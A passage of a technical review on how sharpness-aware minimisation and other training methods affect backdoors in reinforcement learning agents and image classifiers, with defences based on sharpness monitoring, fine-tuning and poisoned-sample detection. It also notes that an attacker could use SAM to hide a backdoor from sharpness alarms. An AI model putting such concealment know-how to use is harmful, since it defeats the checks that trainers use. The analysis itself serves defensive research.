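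*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training tends to make a model favour a few solutions and lose rarer correct ones. With SAM, a small mathematics model solved 67.3% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.8% without it. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 15.2% with SAM and 15.6% without it.

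The main experiments in both papers do not include backdoors. The language-model result is still a reason for caution, because a backdoor is also a rare behaviour that earns reward, and SAM might preserve it too.

### The argument from sharp minima

The case for SAM as a defence rests on the premise that backdoors sit in sharp minima. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) give evidence for this in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. When they trained image classifiers, the dominant eigenvalue of the loss Hessian ended up much larger under each of four backdoor attacks than in clean training. They attribute this to the backdoored network having to fit two different kinds of data, and add that sharpness-aware optimisation "would remove the effect of the backdoor".

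But Karim and colleagues studied how to repair a network that already has a backdoor. The defender retrains the network on a small clean dataset, usually 0.1% to 10% of the size of the training set. Training on clean data doesn't reinforce the backdoor, so it can weaken as the weights change.

On poisoned data, the loss that SAM minimises is low when the agent does the real task well and also takes the target action when the trigger appears. SAM searches for parameters in a flat region of low loss, and an agent with such parameters may well have a working backdoor.

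Ma and colleagues' measurements fit this objection. SAM reduced their backdoored agents' sharpness to an average of 2.11% of its level without SAM. If the backdoors had depended on sharp minima, almost all should have failed.

### Effects on attack success and performance

The table compares training with and without SAM, averaged over the four attacks.

| Attack setting and tasks | ASR without SAM | ASR with SAM | BTP without SAM | BTP with SAM |
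|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, simplest control | 0.698 | 0.697 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| From scratch, physics simulation | 0.608 | 0.579 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| From scratch, simulated robots | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.867 | 0.912 |
| After training, simplest control | 0.736 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After training, physics simulation | 0.234 | 0.295 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After training, simulated robots | 0.178 | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.814 |

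SAM made almost no difference to ASR when models were trained from scratch on poisoned data. On the physics tasks, ASR fell slightly relative to the higher of the paper's two baselines, but if the lower baseline (0.568) is the correct one, ASR rose slightly.

SAM may still hurt an honest trainer by making a backdoor harder to notice. When TrojDRL poisoned the robots' original training, their BTP was 0.720 without SAM and 0.963 with it, while ASR was similar (0.974 and 0.951). A trainer might have investigated a BTP of 0.720, but would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor at 0.963.

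SAM's effect on post-training injection depends on the task. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that SAM is the only intervention that "exacerbates backdoor threats". They don't mention there that SAM made all four attacks less successful on the simplest control tasks, which account for more than half of the backdoor designs. For example, TrojDRL's ASR on these tasks fell from 0.749 to 0.682, and UNIDOOR's from 0.772 to 0.715.

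On the physics tasks, TrojDRL rose from 0.184 to 0.305 and UNIDOOR from 0.326 to 0.438, while the other two attacks changed little. On the robots, TrojDRL rose from 0.344 to 0.778, which accounted for about three quarters of the average increase. UNIDOOR rose from 0.264 to 0.384, BadRL still almost always failed, and SleeperNets fell from 0.099 to 0.082.

TrojDRL's success rate on the robots rose too much for one task to explain the increase. In the study's task-by-task results, TrojDRL without SAM succeeded on 78.5% of triggers on Hopper, 3.4% on Reacher and none on Half Cheetah. With SAM, it averaged 77.8%. If the three robots count equally, that average requires a success rate of at least a third on each, since no rate can exceed 100%. SAM therefore seems to have made the attack work on Reacher and Half Cheetah, where it had been failing.

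The rise in the robots' BTP is less convincing. Most of it came from agents under the SleeperNets attack, whose BTP improved from 0.707 to 0.903 although the attack itself did slightly worse. With BadRL, BTP fell from 0.833 to 0.803. The two averages therefore don't show that SAM generally strengthens both the backdoor and the real task, though both improved under TrojDRL and UNIDOOR.

### Different radii

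The main experiments used a radius of 0.01. Ma and colleagues also tested four larger radii, with TrojDRL in post-training injection on the physics tasks.

| Radius ρ | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 0.184 ± 0.101 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.305 ± 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.354 ± 0.002 | 0.995 |
| 0.03 | 0.403 ± 0.113 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | 0.355 ± 0.047 | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | 0.291 ± 0.081 | 0.992 |

ASR was higher with SAM than without it at every radius, and normal performance barely changed. Part of the gap may come from an unusually low baseline. The tests of clipping limits and power-iteration rounds used the same baseline of 0.184, and 14 of the 15 settings across all three tests gave a higher ASR. But the lowest ASR with SAM, 0.291, is well above the highest with spectral normalisation, 0.233, so a low baseline is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

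### Results with DDPG and MADDPG

Ma and colleagues also tested SAM with two algorithms that work differently from PPO. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor outputs one definite action instead of probabilities. MADDPG extends it to several agents and gives each critic information about all of them during training. With UNIDOOR in the two multi-agent games, the results for post-training injection were:

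| Algorithm and game | ASR without SAM | ASR with SAM | BTP without SAM | BTP with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.405 | 0.466 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| DDPG, WorldComm | 0.499 | 0.607 | 0.950 | 0.920 |
| MADDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MADDPG, WorldComm | 0.011 | 0.212 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

SAM raised ASR in all four comparisons. With MADDPG, the attack failed without SAM but succeeded about a fifth of the time with it. Clean agents' ASR stayed at zero with SAM, so SAM does not cause the target action without a backdoor. The paper reports no measure of spread for these figures, but they make it less likely that the main result is specific to PPO.

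When agents were trained from scratch in these games, SAM changed ASR by less than 0.03 and lowered BTP in all four comparisons, by up to 0.096. Ma and colleagues suggest that the backdoor forms so quickly under SAM that it dominates training and hinders learning of the real task. If so, one might expect ASR to rise too, but it did not.

### The amplification theorem

Ma and colleagues explain the post-training increase as follows. A backdoor makes the loss steep and sharply curved in some direction. SAM exaggerates the gradient in sharply curved directions, as it did for x in the two-weight example, so the agent learns the backdoor faster. Training then settles in a flat region, where later updates for the real task disturb the backdoor less.

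They support the first part with a theorem about a single update. Let g be the average gradient of a batch of experience, and write it as

g = βu + r.

Here u is the backdoor direction, a vector of length 1, and β is the size of the gradient's component along it. The remainder r comes from the normal task and is at right angles to u, so ‖g‖² = β² + ‖r‖². H is the average Hessian over the batch. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

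- The gradients of all poisoned transitions point along u and differ only in size.
- β is positive and r is not zero, so the batch still contains a signal from the normal task.
- u is an eigenvector of H with a positive eigenvalue λ, which means that the loss curves upwards along u.

The proof asks how much an update changes when one poisoned transition gets slightly more weight:

1. An ordinary update moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Its component along u is −ηβ.
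2. A SAM update is approximately −η(g + ρHg/‖g‖). Its component along u is −η(β + ρλβ/‖g‖), because H multiplies the part of g along u by λ and turns none of r towards u.
3. Extra weight on the poisoned transition raises β by a small amount d and leaves r unchanged. The ordinary update changes by −ηd.
4. The ratio β/‖g‖ rises by d‖r‖²/‖g‖³, so the SAM update changes by −ηd(1 + ρλ‖r‖²/‖g‖³).

SAM therefore multiplies the poisoned transition's influence along u by

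1 + ρλ‖r‖²/‖g‖³,

which is greater than 1 whenever λ is positive. Take ρ = 0.01, λ = 50, ‖r‖ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Then ‖g‖ is 0.51 and the factor is about 1.94, so the poisoned transition has nearly twice its usual influence.

### Limits of the theorem

The conclusion depends on the sign of λ. With λ = −50 and everything else unchanged, the factor is about 0.06, and SAM almost cancels the poisoned transition's influence. Negative curvature does occur in the study, where the dominant eigenvalue ranged from −1.677 to 2.651 for one Half Cheetah backdoor and from about −25,838 to 36,426 for another design. Ma and colleagues did not measure curvature along the backdoor direction itself, so λ could be positive or negative.

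The size of the curvature is also a problem. With the gradients from the example, a curvature of λ = 2.651 gives a factor of only 1.05, while λ = 36,426 gives 688. At the larger value, the approximation in step 2, which treats the loss as quadratic over a distance of ρ, probably fails.

PPO's objective gives a reason to expect negative curvature. The unclipped PPO loss for one transition is minus its advantage times the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. If the target action has a large advantage but a probability below one half, its probability rises at an increasing rate as training raises its logit. The loss therefore falls at an increasing rate, so its curvature is negative. A finished agent that seldom takes the target action would start injection in this position.

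Mani and colleagues reach a similar result for continuous actions. In their simplified model, with a radius of 0.1, the sharpness-aware update for an action three standard deviations from the policy's average is 24% weaker than the ordinary update if the action did well and 30% stronger if it did badly. Kim and colleagues also derive a correction that can weaken the usual update towards rewarded answers. On these analyses, SAM would slow the learning of a rare, highly rewarded action, which is the opposite of what the theorem implies.

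None of these calculations covers a whole training run. The full Hessian also reflects normal transitions and the shape of the network, and DDPG's loss contains no action probabilities. The critic's squared-error loss usually curves upwards, and false rewards give the critic large errors to correct, so if SAM amplifies backdoors in PPO, it may do so mainly through the critic. Applying SAM to the actor alone and then to the critic alone would test this. Mani and colleagues made that comparison for safe exploration and found that SAM on the critic alone did not make exploration safer.

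Step 2 implies that SAM multiplies the total pull along any eigenvector by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, or 1.98 in the example. The pull along a direction that helps the agent balance a pole grows by the same factor if its curvature is also 50. SAM therefore favours the backdoor over the real task only if the backdoor's direction is more sharply curved than those of the real task. Ma and colleagues consider this likely, but the theorem does not prove it, even when λ is positive.

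The theorem also describes an early stage, when the normal task still dominates the gradient. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that SAM tends to align the gradient with the Hessian's top eigenvector. If that eigenvector is the backdoor direction, r shrinks relative to β and the theorem's factor approaches 1. Swapping the two sizes in the example, so that β = 0.5 and ‖r‖ = 0.1, gives a factor of 1.04. SAM would still make the total pull along u 1.98 times as strong. The factor shrinks because it measures the effect of adding one poisoned transition, not the combined effect of all of them.

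The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. If SAM doubled a weight's gradient at every update, Adam would cancel the doubling. Poisoned transitions are rare, so the extra gradient they contribute under SAM may be too irregular for Adam to cancel fully, but the factor of 1.94 does not apply directly to training with Adam.

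The theorem also does not explain the pattern of results. Its assumptions fit the early phase of from-scratch poisoning at least as well as they fit post-training injection, yet SAM barely changed ASR when the poisoning was from scratch. Nor does it explain why all four attacks weaken on the simplest tasks. The factor grows in proportion to ρ, but in the radius test ASR peaked at ρ = 0.03 and was lower at 0.05 than at 0.01. However, the spreads are wide enough that the peak could be chance.

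### Exploration as another explanation

SAM might instead help the attacker by keeping agents exploring, since the usual decline in exploration may make fully trained agents harder to attack. Kim and colleagues found that SAM made their language models' answers more varied, and it might do the same for a robot's actions. This would fit the differences between tasks, because an agent with two or three possible actions already tries all of them fairly often.

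This explanation has two problems. The attackers could alter recorded actions, which should have made exploration less important. SAM also raised ASR for DDPG agents, which normally explore through random noise added to the actor's output, and SAM doesn't affect that noise. For PPO, the explanation would be easy to check by recording how random the policy's actions are during injection, with and without SAM.

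## Sharpness-aware minimisation on clean or noisy data, and sharpness as a warning sign

Ma and colleagues attacked agents that were trained with SAM on poisoned experience, and the backdoor sometimes grew stronger. Other researchers have used SAM to remove backdoors from image classifiers and to help agents learn from corrupted data. These results need not conflict if the outcome depends on the data, since training on poisoned data directly reinforces the backdoor and clean data contain nothing that would maintain it.

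### Removing backdoors with clean images

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained network, usually on a small dataset. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to repair backdoored classifiers with a set of clean images 5% the size of the original training set. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor. Against an attack that blends a fixed picture into each poisoned image, it reduced attack success only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed.

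Zhu and colleagues observed that the neurons that react most to a trigger tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore fine-tunes with a variant of SAM that disturbs large weights more. If w is a weight and g its gradient, the uphill step changes that weight by

ρ × w²g ÷ ‖(w₁g₁, w₂g₂, …)‖.

If weights of 1.0 and 0.1 have the same gradient, the step moves the larger one 100 times as far. At the disturbed weights, the gradients are no longer tiny, and they are largest for the neurons linked to the backdoor, so training can change those neurons. Fine-tuning this way shrank neurons' weights generally, and the largest ones most.

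The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

| Dataset and measure | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images | 91.24% | 91.83% | 92.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, attack success | 89.64% | 41.76% | 1.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on clean images | 56.35% | 55.75% | 52.18% |

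Even with a clean set only 1% the size of the training set, FT-SAM kept every attack on CIFAR-10 below 5%.

Later work showed that this repair is incomplete. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used FT-SAM to repair CIFAR-10 classifiers, which lowered attack success to between 2% and 5%. Brief retraining on data that included a few poisoned images then returned it to between 72% and 100%. A network that had never had a backdoor reached at most 8% after the same retraining, so the repaired networks must have retained part of the backdoor. The four other repair methods the paper tested had the same weakness.

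Min and colleagues attribute this to where the repaired weights end up. They mixed the weights of a backdoored network and its repaired version in different proportions. With most repair methods, the backdoor began to work again once the backdoored share was a little over half. When the network had been repaired by fine-tuning on real triggered images with correct labels, the backdoor stayed inactive until that share exceeded 80%, and these networks also withstood the retraining. Defenders rarely have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues designed a method that uses an estimate of the trigger. The method resembles SAM, but its trial step moves towards the old backdoored weights instead of towards higher loss. With this method, attack success averaged 4.55% after the retraining in the same setting.

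Nobody appears to have tried FT-SAM on a reinforcement learning agent. A user who had downloaded a suspect agent could continue training it with SAM in a trusted copy of the task. The post-training experiments of Ma and colleagues do not show whether this would work, because in them the attacker used SAM on poisoned experience. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tried further training against clean opponents without SAM and found that it only modestly reduced attack success.

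### Making poisoned images easier to find

Another defence is to find and discard the poisoned images before training the final network. The defender usually trains a trial network on the suspect data and looks for images whose internal features stand out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that this works poorly when the backdoor is weak, for example because the attacker poisoned few images. They measured a backdoor's strength by how much adding the trigger changes the output of the most affected neurons. This measure correlated with detection performance (0.71) across several attacks, detectors and poisoning rates.

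They therefore tried to strengthen the backdoor, but only in the trial network. Training that network with SAM made the trigger-sensitive neurons react more strongly and could make unrelated neurons react less. The weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons also grew, whereas FT-SAM had shrunk them.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a proof for a two-layer network with two classes. Compared with an ordinary update, a SAM update on a poisoned image raises the input to a neuron if that neuron already pushes the output strongly enough towards the attacker's class. SAM therefore strengthens neurons that the backdoor already uses. The proof covers only single updates, so it does not show how strong the backdoor is at the end of training.

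SAM also spread out the features of clean images within each class, which makes outliers harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the features using 250 clean images per class. They tested the whole procedure with five existing detectors against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags.

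| Detector | Change in true positive rate | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre | +29.8 points | −1.8 points |
| SCAn | +3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Spectral Signature | +24.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 points | +4.0 points |
| Beatrix | +85.5 points | −2.3 points |

The paper's headline gain of "+34.38%" is the average change in true positive rate across five detectors. It is measured in percentage points, not as a relative increase. About half of it comes from Beatrix, which found 13.6% of poisoned images without SAM and 99.1% with it. The other four detectors gained 21.6 points on average.

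SAM can also cause the defender to discard many more clean images. When Activation Clustering was used against BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to images, SAM raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 13.3% and slightly lowered the true positive rate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the defender would discard about 6,300 clean images to remove about 2,400 poisoned ones.

The rescaling also contributed to the gains. Against the blending attack, Beatrix found 5.0% of poisoned images with neither SAM nor rescaling, 27.1% with rescaling alone, 79.8% with SAM alone and 99.8% with both. SAM accounts for most of the improvement here, but the headline figure comes from using both.

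Zhang and colleagues call a backdoor stronger when neurons react more to the trigger, which is different from the attack succeeding more often. Many image attacks already succeed close to 100% of the time at this poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore agrees only loosely with the increase in attack success that Ma and colleagues found on robots.

An honest trainer could try the same approach in reinforcement learning by storing the agent's experience, training a trial agent on it with SAM and looking for states with unusual features. The method might struggle because the attacks in the main study poisoned at most 0.4% of experience. In the image experiments, SAM helped considerably at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but at 0.1% the average true positive rate stayed below 60%. A trial agent trained on another agent's stored experience also might not develop the same backdoor.

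### Corrupted data without a trigger

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. They corrupted 30% of the data for three simulated robots, using three random seeds. They altered only the observations in some tests, and the observations, actions and rewards in others. The corruption was either random or adversarial. Adversarial corruption shifted observations so that an already trained agent would give the recorded action the lowest possible rating.

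They added SAM to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, and to RIQL, a version of IQL designed to tolerate corrupted data. They used a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert.

| Algorithm and corruption | Average score without SAM | Average score with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.47 | 44.40 |
| IQL, adversarial | 22.45 | 36.03 |
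| RIQL, random | 33.97 | 39.47 |
| RIQL, adversarial | 38.20 | 40.09 |

IQL scored higher with SAM in all 12 comparisons. Nearly half of its gain under adversarial corruption came from one Hopper comparison, where the score rose from 16.33 to 55.34 with a standard deviation of almost 28. Xu and Chen also describe RIQL's improvement as consistent, but RIQL scored lower with SAM in four of its 12 comparisons. They chose SAM's radius separately for each algorithm, robot and type of corruption, so the gains may be somewhat larger than a user would get from one fixed setting.

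In these experiments they applied SAM only to the network that estimates V(s), the value of a state. They chose this network after testing RIQL on Half Cheetah, where the score without SAM was 26.03. At a radius of 0.1, the score rose to 29.35 with SAM on this network alone. It fell to 24.32 with SAM on the actor alone, and to 23.76 with SAM only on the network that estimates Q(s, a).

These results are not evidence about backdoors, because the data contained no trigger and so there was no attack success rate to measure. Xu and Chen measured how well agents do the real task, which corresponds to benign task performance in the main study. In from-scratch poisoning, SAM also raised benign task performance slightly but hardly changed attack success, so an agent can learn its real task better from poisoned data and still learn the backdoor.

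### How far the data explain the results

Comparing Zhu and colleagues with Zhang and colleagues gives the best support for the idea that the data determine the outcome. The two teams share two members and used similar networks and CIFAR-10, but they found opposite changes in the weights of trigger-sensitive neurons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of poisoned data.

But the studies differed in more than their data. Zhu and colleagues started from a finished network, scaled each disturbance by the size of the weight and used a radius of 2. Zhang and colleagues trained a new network with ordinary SAM and a radius of 0.1. A better-controlled test would continue training two copies of one backdoored network with identical SAM settings, one on clean data and the other on poisoned data.

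Fine-tuning on clean data also weakens backdoors without SAM. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 60% of the reduction in attack success that FT-SAM achieved. In reinforcement learning, SAM strengthened attacks on some tasks and weakened them on others, even though every agent under attack learned from poisoned experience. SAM therefore doesn't simply strengthen whatever the data teach. The presence of poisoned data explains why SAM can't be relied on to remove a backdoor during training, but not when SAM will make the backdoor stronger.

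*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) links flat minima in image classifiers to backdoors that survive later fine-tuning on clean data. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (2026) makes the same link for language models. If the same holds for agents, using SAM on data that turns out to be poisoned might make the backdoor harder to remove.

### Sharpness as an alarm

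Sharpness might reveal a backdoor even if flattening the loss does not stop one. Ma and colleagues compared the ranges of sharpness, weight magnitude and effective rank in ordinary training and under attack. The gap between the lowest and highest values was 635% larger under attack for sharpness, 99% larger for weight magnitude and 19% larger for effective rank. They suggest that a trainer could monitor sharpness and investigate sudden spikes or drops.

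This is a reason to test sharpness as an alarm, but it does not show that the alarm would work. A range depends only on the highest and lowest values and tends to widen with more runs, so a fair comparison needs similar numbers of clean and backdoored runs. A few extreme agents could also produce a wide range even if most backdoored agents looked normal. A trainer needs to know how many backdoored agents and how many clean ones would set off the alarm. Ma and colleagues report neither figure, although their runs should contain much of the data needed to estimate both.

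They point out that sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single threshold to work. Part of the variation may come from the scale of the rewards, because they normalised rewards for the three robots but not for the other tasks. A trainer with earlier clean runs of the same task could use them to set a threshold, but someone training an agent for a new task would have no such runs for comparison.

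Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the causes of false alarms are poorly understood. One possible cause is plasticity loss, which often comes with a sharp loss landscape too. A large, rare but legitimate reward might also cause a spike, as when an agent reaches a distant goal for the first time. Most of the other training methods, including weight clipping, made the loss landscape of backdoored agents even sharper, so a threshold set for ordinary training might not suit an agent trained with clipping.

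SAM has the opposite effect and could hide the signal. If it shrank the range to 2.11% of its original size, as it did sharpness on average, the range would fall from 7.35 times that in ordinary training to about 0.16 times. This rough calculation suggests that a backdoored agent trained with SAM could look less suspicious than a clean agent trained without it. A trainer using SAM would have to set the threshold from clean agents also trained with SAM, and the difference between clean and backdoored agents might then be too small to detect.

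A trainer can monitor sharpness if the poisoning happens while the agent is being trained from scratch. But if an attacker injects the backdoor after training, the user can examine only the finished agent, and the attacker may have used SAM to flatten its loss.

A finished agent's sharpness also depends on the data used to measure it. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned images. The loss was usually flat on clean images. On poisoned images, its sharpness depended on the attack, and it was sharp even for BadNets. Exceptions included WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, for which the loss was also very sharp on clean images. A user who has only clean data could therefore get a reassuring measurement from a backdoored network. *BackdoorBench* concludes that sharpness distinguishes well between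 attacks and between defences, but that researchers still need an accurate way to measure it.

A theorem by Karim and colleagues leaves the same gap. They assume that the gradient of the loss can change faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and conclude that the poisoned samples then set the limit on how sharply the overall loss can curve. A higher limit allows a sharper loss but does not guarantee one, so a backdoored network could still have a flat loss.

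### Testing whether a flat region stays flat

A more sensitive test checks whether a network stays in a flat region when further training disturbs it. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) start from a finished classifier and apply a few SAM updates, typically ten, each on a small random batch of training data. They record the sharpness at every step and calculate how much it fluctuates, after adjusting for the size of the loss. They call the result directional sharpness.

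Small batches matter because gradients can cancel. If half the training examples push a weight up and the other half push it down equally hard, the average gradient is zero, and a measurement based on it makes the loss look flat. The gradients in a small random batch seldom cancel exactly. If each example's gradient has length 1 and the full average is zero, the gradient of a batch of 16 typically has a length of about 1 ÷ √16 = 0.25. Tan and colleagues expect the gradients of different examples to oppose each other in this way in backdoored networks.

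In each test, they compared a sound network with a faulty one of nearly equal accuracy. The table shows how many times higher each measure was for the faulty network.

| Fault | Ordinary sharpness | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from 1% poisoned images | 1.7 | 16.4 |
| Reliance on a misleading coloured square | 1.04 | 11.9 |
| 10% wrong labels, training stopped early | 1.01 | 5.6 |
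| 10% wrong labels, 200 rounds of training | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Directional sharpness separated the backdoored network from the sound one far better than ordinary sharpness did. Both measurements used only clean training data, so the tester did not need to know the trigger. Tan and colleagues also report that directional sharpness remained the best signal against a backdoor attack designed to account for sharpness.

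However, wrong labels and misleading features also raise directional sharpness, so a high value does not identify a backdoor. Ordinary sharpness is no more specific, since after equally long training it was about as high for the network with wrong labels as for the backdoored one. The optimiser also affects directional sharpness. Of two networks trained without any deliberate fault, the one trained with ordinary gradient descent had a value of 5.711 and the one trained with SAM had 1.123. That fivefold difference is almost as large as the effect of wrong labels in the early-stopped test, so a tester would need to know how the network was trained.

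Nobody appears to have tried directional sharpness on reinforcement learning agents. Ma and colleagues show an example with nearly orthogonal gradients, which suggests that it might work. But the theory behind the measure assumes a network close to a minimum, with a small training loss on a fixed dataset. A PPO agent's data and targets keep changing, so sharpness may fluctuate considerably even in a clean agent.

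## Four related methods, and combinations of methods

Besides weight clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM, Ma and colleagues tested layer normalisation, weight decay, Shrink & Perturb and ReDo. Layer normalisation matters most of these four because it produced the study's largest average reduction in attack success in from-scratch poisoning. Developers also combine these methods, so they need to know whether the protective effects add up.

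### How the four methods work

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed layer normalisation to shorten training. For each input separately, it replaces a unit's summed input a with

(a − μ) ÷ σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the summed inputs across the layer. Each unit then applies its own learned scale and offset.

Weight decay adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so every update also pulls the weights towards zero. Ma and colleagues used a very small penalty coefficient of 0.00001.

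Shrink & Perturb multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and then adds a little random noise. Ash and Adams designed it for networks that continue training as new data arrive (*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, 2019). Ma and colleagues took the noise from a freshly initialised network. This variant also appears in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022).

ReDo resets dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It scores each neuron by dividing the neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer. If the score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1, ReDo gives the neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

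Shrinking alone is unlikely to remove a backdoor. Ash and Adams proved that in a ReLU network without offsets, shrinking all the weights leaves the highest-scoring output unchanged for every input. An agent with such a network would still prefer the target action when the trigger appears. The study's agents use tanh units with offsets, so the proof doesn't cover them exactly, but any protection would probably have to come from the noise or the training that follows.

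ReDo has a better rationale, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger looks dormant. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when the trigger appears, which happens in 0.4% of states, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.004. If the layer's average is 0.5, the neuron's dormancy score is 0.008, so ReDo would reset it. Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant neurons did not affect an agent's performance, so the reset should have little effect on performance either.

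The rationale is weaker for tanh units. A tanh unit stuck near −1 or 1 is of little use for learning but has a high score, so ReDo does not reset it. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses a related reset method on tanh networks and changes the method's measure of a unit's usefulness to account for this saturation.

### Results for the four methods

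Each cell gives ASR and then BTP, averaged over the four attacks.

| Attack setting and tasks | No intervention | Layer normalisation | Weight decay | Shrink & Perturb | ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, simplest control | 0.698 / 0.971 | 0.720 / 0.897 | 0.695 / 0.980 | 0.696 / 0.981 | 0.689 / 0.975 |
| From scratch, physics simulation | 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.517 / 0.996 | 0.606 / 0.985 | 0.576 / 0.989 | 0.595 / 0.987 |
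| From scratch, simulated robots | 0.595 / 0.867 | 0.455 / 0.846 | 0.502 / 0.834 | 0.479 / 0.834 | 0.500 / 0.829 |
| After training, simplest control | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.729 / 0.912 | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.726 / 1.000 | 0.736 / 0.984 |
| After training, physics simulation | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.225 / 1.000 | 0.195 / 1.000 | 0.213 / 1.000 |
| After training, simulated robots | 0.178 / 0.745 | 0.125 / 0.568 | 0.124 / 0.603 | 0.108 / 0.516 | 0.152 / 0.605 |

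For weight decay after training, the averages for the physics and robot tasks come from the study's results for individual attacks. The paper's printed ASR averages, 0.251 and 0.163, don't match those results.

Weight decay may not have been active in some runs. On the physics tasks, TrojDRL and BadRL had the same ASR and BTP with and without weight decay, to three decimal places, in both attack settings. The spreads were also identical. Even a small penalty changes the weights at every update, and such differences usually grow over a long run, so either the penalty had no effect in those runs or somebody copied the figures.

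The falls in ASR on the robots in from-scratch poisoning should also be interpreted with caution. TrojDRL's ASR there was 0.974 with no intervention and between 0.859 and 0.883 with six of the seven interventions. Six such different methods are unlikely to weaken the attack by almost the same amount. A simpler explanation is that the normal rate is about 0.87 and the runs with no intervention were unusually favourable to the attacker. If so, part of the apparent benefit of all six methods is due to chance.

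### Layer normalisation in more detail

In from-scratch poisoning, layer normalisation lowered average ASR by 8.84%, from about 0.644 to 0.587. More than half of the reduction came from SleeperNets on the robots, where ASR fell from 0.493 to 0.107. UNIDOOR still succeeded on 71% to 82% of triggers in every group of tasks. On the simplest control tasks, the other three attacks became more successful.

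Ma and colleagues believe that layer normalisation works by making the network respond internally to a triggered state more as it does to normal states. This is partly true of any large trigger. Take the CartPole trigger that sets the cart's speed to 100, and suppose that the first-layer weights on that reading average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The trigger adds about 20 or −20 to a typical unit's summed input, enough to saturate the unit. Layer normalisation divides the layer's summed inputs by their standard deviation, which is about 20, so the typical signal becomes about 1 or −1, much as in a normal state. A trigger of 1,000 would produce almost the same signals as a trigger of 100.

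But the trigger still determines the pattern of those signals, and the second layer can learn to recognise this pattern as easily as any other. If the pole's angle adds 0.1 to a unit's summed input, it adds only 0.005 after the division, so the network can barely detect the angle. The explanation also suggests that layer normalisation should help most against very large triggers, yet the simplest control tasks include the largest triggers in the study and show no benefit when training from scratch.

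The best results came from the two multi-agent games, where Ma and colleagues used UNIDOOR with DDPG and MADDPG. The table gives ASR with and without layer normalisation (LN).

| Algorithm and game | From scratch, without LN | From scratch, with LN | After training, without LN | After training, with LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.405 | 0.417 |
| DDPG, WorldComm | 0.549 | 0.185 | 0.499 | 0.469 |
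| MADDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.654 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MADDPG, WorldComm | 0.497 | 0.104 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

These from-scratch reductions are far larger than any average effect in the main experiment. With layer normalisation, BTP was 1.000 in three of the four cases, at least as high as without it. In the fourth, MADDPG in Predator-Prey, it fell from 0.958 to 0.849. The evidence is still limited, since it covers one attack and four backdoor designs, and the paper reports no measures of spread. All four triggers set a sensor reading to 0, which need not be an unusual value in these games, so trigger size does not explain the result either.

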